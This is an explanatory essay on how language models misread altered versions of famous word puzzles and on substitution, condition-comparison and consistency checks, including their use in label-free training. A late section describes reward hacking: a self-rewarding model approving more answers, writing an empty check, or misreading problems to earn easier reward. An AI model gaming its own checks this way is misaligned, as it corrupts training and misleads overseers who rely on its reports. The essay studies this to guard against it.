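Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI trained GPT-4 specifically on CRT questions. They suspect it was trained more generally in step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI has not published the details. Rewording the questions doesn't rule out familiarity, because a model trained on hundreds of explanations of the bat-and-ball problem may detect the same pattern in a problem about kitchen appliances.

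GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on the CRT, which is probably why scores for the models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The intuitive wrong answer can still mislead models, though. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method that explores several lines of reasoning and uses a small predictor to score them. On the bat-and-ball problem, the predictor may give a high score to subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 because it reads like sound reasoning. The method then commits to that approach and may never explore the algebra that leads to 5 cents.

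### When 10 cents is the right answer

Suppose someone changes the problem so that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball. The ball now costs 10 cents. A model that recalls the famous version may answer 5 cents, having learned that 10 cents is the common wrong answer.

A substitution check exposes this error if the model tests the answer against the text. If it tests the answer against the version it remembers, the check gives the wrong result for both answers:

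| Candidate answer | Problem used in the check | Bat | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | the altered text | $1.00 | $1.10 | passes |
| 5 cents | the altered text | $1.00 | $1.05 | fails |
| 10 cents | the famous version | $1.10 | $1.20 | fails |
| 5 cents | the famous version | $1.05 | $1.10 | passes |

So checking from memory can introduce an error, because a model that read the altered text correctly and answered 10 cents might change its answer to 5 cents.

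A model can score well on an altered problem without reading it carefully. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase from the bat-and-ball questions, text-davinci-003 got every one right, even though it nearly always gave the intuitive wrong answer on the CRT questions. It seems to have subtracted one number from the other in both cases, which happens to be correct in the altered version. A model that always recalls the famous answer would get the original right and the altered version wrong. Testing a model on both versions is more useful because only a model that solves both has shown that it can tell them apart.

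### Tests with altered puzzles

In an early test of this kind, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) altered the widgets problem so that people walked together instead of working together. Twice as many workers make twice as much, but a group of walkers covers the same distance however many people are in it. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3 fell from 62 to 22 percent. Of the wrong answers that the tested models gave to the altered problems, 52.8 percent still used the number of people in the calculation, as the original method requires.

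Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a larger set of 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at elementary-school level. In the original problem in one pair, two cars start in cities 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, so they meet after 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

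Substitution works here as it does for the bat and ball. After 2.3 hours, the cars have covered about 138 and 162 kilometres, which add up to 300. The answer therefore passes if the checker still treats the cars as approaching each other, but fails if the checker uses the altered text, because the cars would be 600 kilometres apart by then.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 86.1 percent of the original problems and 29.9 percent of the altered ones. No other model solved more of the altered problems. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26.8 percent of the altered problems without its thinking mode and 25.1 percent with it.

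Part of the drop may come from reasonable guesses about what the writer meant. Someone who sees a famous puzzle with one word changed may suspect a typo, and a model that answers the intended question is arguably being helpful. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems contained no errors and to follow the literal meaning. o1's score on the altered problems rose to 41.0 percent, still less than half its score on the originals. Some of the wording may also mislead. The English translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars approaching each other, although the Chinese is clearer.

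The models did worst on altered problems with no solution, where o1 was right 13.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3.1 percent. A check can help with these only if the method allows for a problem having no solution. When the cars drive apart, every candidate time fails the check, which should lead the solver to ask whether any answer exists. Progressive Rectification Prompting, which tries again after each failed check, would instead return its last attempt.

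Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, examined models' reasoning. They altered 84 competition-level mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have trivial solutions. One puzzle is based on the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits keeps breeding, but it makes the rabbits permanently infertile. The number of rabbits should therefore stay the same, but one reasoning model's output treated the infertility as temporary and gave the familiar growing sequence.

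In most of the comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did worse than the ordinary one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 67.7 percent of the puzzles without its thinking mode and 37.2 percent with it. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes, and another Alibaba reasoning model, QwQ-32B, beat its ordinary counterpart on the puzzles.

Jang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the actual conditions. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B understood the puzzle's conditions in 96 percent of its attempts, but only 38 percent of those attempts ended in a correct answer. So the model usually understood the conditions at first and then dropped or reinterpreted one later. Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. A model may keep proposing new interpretations of a plain sentence, dismiss a condition as a typo or translation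 error, or attend to only some of the instructions.

Checking an answer is less reliable at the end of a long chain of reasoning. By then, the model may be misremembering the problem, and if so, it will test its answer against the wrong version.

The most recent results suggest that the weakness has shrunk in at least some models. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 pairs of riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick, but the models tended to answer as if there were one.

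| Test | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, widgets | Claude 3 | 62.0% | 22.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| Jang and colleagues, AIME problems | Qwen3-32B, thinking | 72.8% | 29.6% |
| Jang and colleagues, MATH500 problems | Qwen3-32B, thinking | 85.5% | 30.6% |
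| Fascendini and colleagues, riddles | average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

The rows use different puzzles, so they don't show a trend over time. But the best model in the newest test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 91 percent of the original and altered riddles correctly overall. Even if it got every original right, it must have solved at least about 82 percent of the altered ones. A language model therefore won't necessarily recite the famous version.

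Fascendini and colleagues switched off thinking in all nine models and asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to check their answers. It is unclear whether thinking would have helped. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no reliable difference in bias between reasoning models and similar models that don't reason at length, but it measured biases in decisions, such as anchoring and framing, not errors in word problems.

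### How much familiarity explains

Fascendini and colleagues also measured each model's familiarity with the riddles directly, by giving it the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, so they had almost certainly seen them before. Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the originals.

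The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the well-remembered riddles were simply easier, models should have done better on both versions. Remembering a riddle therefore seems to help with the original and hurt with the altered version, although the study can't show what share of the errors this causes.

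People showed the opposite pattern. One hundred adults at Princeton solved 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered riddles. A person who hasn't heard the riddle takes the words literally, which hurts on the original and helps on the altered one.

A current model's correct answer of 5 cents on the CRT is weak evidence of how it got there, because the model may have worked the answer out, checked it or remembered it. Changing the numbers rules out a remembered answer but not a remembered method, so a tester also needs a version in which the usual method gives the wrong answer.

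### Misreading in ordinary school problems

Most word problems are not famous, and models have misread those too. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, took 300 problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, and classified the 82 that GPT-3.5 got wrong. They did so once with GPT-3.5 itself as the judge and once by hand:

| Type of error | Judged by GPT-3.5 | Judged by hand |
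|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the text | 54 | 64 |
| Calculation | 18 | 6 |
| Missing step | 10 | 12 |

By the manual count, 78 percent of the errors came from misunderstanding and only 7 percent from calculation.

Another manual count gives a lower figure. In *RCoT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 arithmetic problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and attributed 45 of the errors to misreading. The model had invented or changed a condition in 31 of these, overlooked one in 6, and answered a different question in 8. The other 55 were errors of calculation, logic or other kinds. The two studies probably define misreading differently, since Zhong and colleagues also count a lack of common sense as misunderstanding. For models of that generation, misreading seems to account for roughly half to three quarters of errors.

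These figures are old and describe GPT-3.5, which solved about 79 percent of GSM8K. Later in 2024, *Scheherazade* chained several word problems together to make harder ones and again found misunderstanding to be the largest category of error. Misunderstanding accounted for GPT-4o's errors, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made more varied errors.

GSM8K can no longer settle the question for stronger models, because too many of their apparent errors may be faults in the test. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 of its problems, checking those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key. Eleven of the official answers were wrong, and nine questions were ambiguous, which makes it unclear what would count as misreading them. If a model scores 97 percent, faults like these could account for up to two of the three points it loses.

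### Recovering the numbers of the wrong problem

The masked-condition check, in which the model hides a given number and works back to it from the answer, can miss a misreading just as ordinary substitution can, although it looks like a stricter test. For example, it would miss the error if a model misread the original bat-and-ball problem as saying that the bat costs $1.00, and answered 10 cents.

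| Hidden number | Recovered under the misreading | Recovered from the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10, the total | $1.00 + $0.10 = $1.10, matches | $1.10 + $0.10 = $1.20, fails |
| $1.00, the bat's price or the difference | $1.10 − $0.10 = $1.00, matches | $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90, fails |

The model recovers both hidden numbers, so 10 cents passes every version of the check, even the strict one that requires all the numbers to match. More attempts don't help, because the model recovers the right number each time. The correct answer, 5 cents, fails both tests.

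Checking the numbers against the problem can't catch a misreading that changes only how they are related, but it may catch one that changes a number. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, a bridge holds 5,000 pounds, a truck weighs 3,755 pounds with its driver, and the task is to find how many 15-pound boxes the truck can carry. ChatGPT added a pound to each box for packaging, making it 16 pounds, and answered 77. This answer passes a check that also uses 16 pounds, since 77 boxes bring the truck to 4,987 pounds and one more would make it too heavy. But a checker that rereads the text and uses 15 pounds will find room for six more boxes.

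### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

If the numbers all fit, the remaining option is to compare the problem the model solved with the problem it received. Xue and colleagues' method, called RCoT, does this in four steps:

1. The model reads its own solution and writes down the problem that the solution seems to answer.
2. It breaks both this problem and the original into lists of conditions.
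3. It compares the lists one condition at a time, and then compares the two questions.
4. If it finds a difference, it receives a description of the difference and revises the solution.

If a solution begins "The bat costs $1.00", the problem rebuilt from it would include that condition. The original condition, that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, doesn't follow from the rebuilt conditions, so comparing the two problems exposes the misreading that substitution missed.

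The comparison between the original problem and the rebuilt one has to be detailed. In one example, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3, which makes 3 groups. In the rebuilt problem, the question became how many groups of 3 all the items would make. When the model compared the two problems as wholes, it classified them as essentially the same. When it compared them condition by condition, it identified the difference, which was that only the eggs were to go into groups. On GSM8K, comparing whole problems lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 79.0 to 74.2 percent, while the detailed comparison raised it to 82.0 percent.

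The analysis of 100 wrong answers shows which errors the method can find:

| Error | Wrong answers | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented or changed a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Calculation, logic or other | 55 | 0 |

RCoT found 26 of the 45 misreadings and none of the other errors. Substitution is good at catching wrong calculations but poor at catching misreadings, so the two methods complement each other. RCoT can detect a misreading only if it shows in the solution's wording. A solution such as "the bat costs $1.00 more, so subtract $1.00 from $1.10" repeats the condition correctly and then misuses it. The problem rebuilt from that solution would probably match the original, so catching the error would require a substitution check.

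Telling the model what it misread matters as much as finding the error. When Xue and colleagues still detected errors but told the model only that its answer was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.0 to 80.0 percent. When people wrote the feedback, accuracy was 94.6 percent with explanations and 86.3 percent without. Similarly, in the human experiments, an explanation helped far more than marking the answer wrong.

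RCoT's gain in accuracy is modest for the amount of text it uses. Averaged over seven datasets, one run of RCoT reached 79.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for a vote among 30 plain answers, though it used only a third as much text. A vote among three runs of RCoT used about as much text as the 30 plain answers and reached 84.5 percent.

### Restating the conditions first

Zhong and colleagues try to prevent the misreading. They prompt the model to extract the core question, list the information needed to answer it, and then solve the problem using both. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78.9 to 82.3 percent and GPT-4's from 94.6 to 97.1 percent.

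In the sample of 300 problems, misunderstandings fell from 64 to 39 by the manual count, and all errors together fell from 82 to 44. Accuracy therefore rose by almost 13 percentage points, nearly four times the gain on the full test set, so the sample probably overstates the method's benefit. Most of the misunderstandings still remained. A model that misreads a sentence can list the misread version, and because the prompt limits the list to the most useful information, the model may shorten "costs $1.00 more than the ball" to "bat: $1.00".

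Restating also does little for a model that reads the condition correctly and later overrides it. Jang and colleagues tried three versions of a note saying that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions. The best version raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6 to 42.7 percent without lowering its score on the originals. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on the altered problems further, to 51.5 percent, but lowered the score on the originals from 72.8 to 28.7 percent. Reminders can also reduce accuracy. When Yan and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Pro to take the problem literally, its score on the original problems in their study fell from 81.9 to 44.4 percent. They found that models given this instruction often became too strict about wording.

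A more direct approach is to show the model the famous puzzle alongside the altered one. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 the original problem and its solution as an example, and told it to read literally, its score on the altered problems rose from 29.9 to 49.4 percent. Having the original makes the difference between the two problems easier to notice, but someone has to know which famous puzzle the text resembles.

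### Having a second model write the conditions

A second model that sees only the problem can't pick up a misreading from the first model's solution. Zhong and colleagues tested part of this idea by having different models extract the question and the information from problems that GPT-3.5 then solved. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's extracts than with its own, and worse with extracts from Llama-2-70B, a weaker model. A second model is therefore useful only if it reads the problem at least as well as the first.

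GPT-3.5 saw the extracts before it answered and could adopt any mistake in them, so this was not yet a check. In a check, one model would answer the problem and a second would list its conditions, neither seeing the other's output. A program or a third model would then substitute the answer into the list. If the first model misread the bat-and-ball problem and answered 10 cents, but the second read it correctly, the answer would fail. A failure wouldn't show which of the two had misread the problem.

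Two models are unlikely to share an odd invention such as the extra pound of packaging. They are much more likely to share a misreading from a famous puzzle, because developers train their models on much of the same web text. All nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested did worse on the altered riddles, and none that Yan and colleagues tested reached 30 percent on the altered problems without help. If two models each fail on half of a set of altered puzzles, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about a quarter of the set. If they fail on the same puzzles, both will fail on half, and the second model adds nothing. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth. The models may also agree on a wrong reading if a sentence is ambiguous, or if both mistake an unusual condition for a typo and correct it without saying so.

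A partial safeguard is to have the model copy each condition word for word when it lists them, then run an ordinary text search to confirm that each quotation appears in the problem. If the model lists "$1.00 more than the ball" when the text has only "the bat costs $1.00", the search will fail. The search should also flag any sentence missing from the list, since a model can quote accurately and still skip the condition that matters.

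## Using the check where there is no answer key

Grading or training a language model usually requires an answer key. New questions may not have one, and paying people to write one doesn't work for problems that most people get wrong. A substitution check needs only the text of the problem, so it can replace the key even when nobody involved knows the answers.

Suppose seven of ten labellers answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem and three answer 5. A majority vote puts 10 cents in the key and marks the three correct labellers wrong. Any training method that rewards agreement with the key will then teach a model to answer 10 cents. Substituting 10 cents back into the problem rules it out, however many people chose it, because the total comes to $1.20 instead of $1.10. If all ten labellers had written 10 cents, the check would leave the question without an answer, which is better than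 a wrong entry in the key.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions without answers by using the model's own majority vote as the answer key. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the key. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

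This works surprisingly well on competition mathematics. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. The trained model even did better than a vote among the original model's answers. The researchers trained it on the same questions they tested it on, but without the answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

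The method can work even when the majority vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37 percent of the questions, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. When the majority answer is wrong, every wrong answer that differs from it still gets the correct reward, zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit", and it happened often because the model's wrong answers were spread over many different numbers.

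When the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

1 − *w* − *c*,

where *w* is the share of solutions that give the majority's wrong answer and *c* is the share that give the correct one. Suppose two solutions out of ten agree on a wrong number, one is correct, and the other seven each give a different wrong number. The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are right.

A lure removes this protection. If seven answers are 10 cents and three are 5 cents, *w* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.3. The wrong answers all earn 1 and the correct ones all earn 0, so every reward is wrong. Each round of training then increases the majority for 10 cents.

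As with a crowd of people, sampling more answers makes this worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If each sample has a chance of being right that is γ below one half, the majority of *m* samples is wrong with probability at least

1 − e^(−2*m*γ²).

For a model that answers 5 cents 30 percent of the time, γ is 0.2, so a vote among 65 samples picks 10 cents at least 99.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues separate this bias from the random variation between samples, which shrinks as *m* grows. They argue that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a vote can be equally decisive whether the majority is right or wrong. That is true of the vote count, but a substitution check also uses the problem's conditions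 as evidence.

Other signals from the model's own output have similar problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each next token could identify the hard science problems where voting lowers accuracy. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes another training method, Intuitor, which rewards the model's certainty instead of its agreement with the majority. Intuitor would probably reward a lure too, if the model is sure of it.

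### Rewarding answers that fit together

Two answers can contradict each other even when nobody knows the right answer to either question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use such contradictions to find errors. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage.

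Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change who should win, but in 0.6 percent of the positions it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In each of these cases, at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

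A model can also pass a consistency test with wrong answers. For example, a model that subtracts one amount from the other in the bat-and-ball problem will answer 10 cents. If a tester doubles both amounts and expects the answer to double, the model will answer 20 cents and pass. Asking separately for the bat's price and comparing the difference between the two prices with the stated $1.00 would expose the error, but this is a substitution check. It shows that the model's prices are wrong, not just that two answers disagree, because it takes the problem's text as true.

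Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use consistency to produce training labels. A model receives many claims, such as proposed solutions to word problems, and has to label each one true or false. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

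Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. For mathematics, the method checks only that two different answers to the same question are not both labelled true. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

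Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model on these labels, and it judged GSM8K solutions with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for training on the true labels. They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check by other means.

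On the bat-and-ball problem, ICM's rule prevents the model from labelling both 10 cents and 5 cents true, but allows it to choose either. The choice then depends on mutual predictability. If the set also includes the widget and lily-pad problems, labelling the three correct answers true forms one coherent pattern, and labelling the three lures true forms another, roughly "what most people would say". The method picks the pattern whose labels the model can better predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this dependence on the model explicit by defining coherence relative to what the model learned in its original training.

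Two experiments show how such methods can find the wrong pattern. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem from a pair, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the opposite case, in which something irrelevant stands out more than the truth. They gave models one right and one wrong solution to each GSM8K problem and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They did not test ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

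An obvious answer may stand out in the same way, although Canavan and colleagues did not test this. A substitution check could add another penalty to ICM's score for each answer that the model labels true but that breaks a condition of its problem. Labelling 10 cents true would then lower the score even if that label fitted all the others.

### Giving checked answers more votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to Zuo and colleagues' method because a popular wrong answer can otherwise dominate the training. A second language model translates each solution into a Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets extra votes, and five votes worked best for one of the main models. The answer with the most votes then becomes the label.

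This method beat the plain vote in all 15 comparisons of models and test sets. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 percent on AIME 2024 with this method and 15.8 percent with the plain vote. But whether the method can reject a lure depends on what the program checks. A program that repeats the calculation 110 − 100 only confirms the wrong answer, 10 cents. The table shows the ten labellers' votes, assuming every check is correct.

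| Check that earns five votes | Votes for 10 cents | Votes for 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| Repeating the solution's calculation | 35 | 15 |
| Substituting the answer into the conditions | 7 | 15 |

Repeating the calculation multiplies both totals by five and leaves the wrong answer ahead, whereas substitution reverses the result.

The check has to be fairly accurate. If it passes 90 percent of the correct answers, 5 cents gets 13.8 votes on average, and it stays ahead of 10 cents only if the check passes fewer than about 24 percent of the 10-cent answers. Liao and colleagues' verifier correctly judged about 73 percent of one model's solutions. They found that throwing out every solution that failed was less reliable than giving extra votes to those that passed, and that a very weak verifier made the labels less stable than a plain vote did.

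Their experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to substitution. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different". The verifier writes the statements as logical constraints, and a solver program tests the proposed answer against them. If A is a knight and B a knave, A's statement fits, but B's doesn't, because it is true and knaves always lie. If A is a knave and B a knight, both statements fit. A check of A's statement alone would accept both answers.

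The model solved 52.1 percent of these puzzles before training. Training on majority answers lowered this to 48.6 percent, while training with the check raised it to 78.5 percent. This is the best evidence here that testing answers against a problem's conditions can make training work when majority answers are misleading. However, it comes from only one small model and puzzles with two characters, and some of the gain may have come from the verifier's own ability.

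No published study appears to have tested any of these training methods on CRT-style questions. The closest evidence comes from *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tested voting without training. It asked models to predict the effects of policies, including cases where the real effect was counter-intuitive. On one group of those counter-intuitive cases, a vote among ten answers raised accuracy only from 69 to 71.9 percent, because the models kept giving the same wrong answer. This suggests that rewarding the majority answer in training would also fail on questions with an intuitive wrong answer, but the study's questions were about economics and had no conditions to substitute an answer into.

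### When a model passes its own check without being right

Liao and colleagues also used the model being trained as its own verifier. This beat the plain vote on AIME 2024 for all three models they tried, by 0.9, 3.6 and 3.4 percentage points. The smallest gain is well within the variation between runs. Still, a model can apparently learn something from rewards that depend partly on its own check.

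Training is risky here because it also changes the checker. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) examines a method in which one model answers questions, scores its answers, and trains on those scores. If the reward is just the model's own verdict, the model can increase its reward by approving more answers. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the original version of this method did poorly on mathematical reasoning, so that paper has the model judge individual steps instead.

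A model that writes its own substitution check could learn to write the empty check, which passes for any price. A tester can detect this without knowing the answer. The bat-and-ball problem has only one solution, so a check that accepts both 10 cents and 30 cents must be broken. This makes ICM's rule that two different answers can't both be true useful, even though it doesn't identify the correct one.

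This test doesn't detect a check based on a misreading. "The bat costs $1.00 and the ball costs 10 cents" is coherent, and so is "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the ball costs 5 cents". Each reading accepts exactly one price for the ball, so the test flags neither. If a model supplies both the conditions and the answer and is rewarded for making them agree, it earns the same reward for either reading.

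A model may even get more reward for misreading the problem, because the misread version is easier. Suppose the misread version takes one subtraction and the model solves it 98 percent of the time, but it solves the correctly read version only 80 percent of the time. If the reward depends only on whether the answer fits the conditions as the model understood them, the average reward is 0.98 for misreading and 0.80 for reading correctly. These numbers are invented, but any such difference would push the model towards misreading.

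A person or a separate model therefore has to write the conditions before training starts, so that the model being trained cannot earn a reward by changing the check. If that person or separate model misreads the problem, however, the program will reward the wrong answer every time. The precautions against misreading therefore matter more here than in a single check.

Keeping a few questions with known answers out of the training also helps. If the model passes its check more often but gets no better at those questions, it is probably learning to satisfy the check. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can go unnoticed without any true labels.

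### Questions with nothing to substitute into

Many questions, such as trivia questions and essay requests, contain no condition that an answer could violate. The same is true of some arithmetic problems, which need the masked-condition check instead.

Substitution might still help when only some questions in a set have conditions that an answer can be tested against. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) includes a version of majority-vote training that ignores every question where the majority answer was wrong, but the researchers needed the true answers to find those questions. Substitution could find wrong majority answers on the questions with testable conditions, and training would still use the majority answer for the others.

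Training on questions with checks may also help with other questions. When Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on AIME 2024, the version with checks beat the plain vote by 2.5 points on each of the two other mathematics sets. All three sets contain mathematics problems, so it is unknown whether such gains extend to questions that have no conditions.

Some of those questions still allow a consistency test. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions and found that it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. The case file has no equation for checking either decision, but the two are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong.
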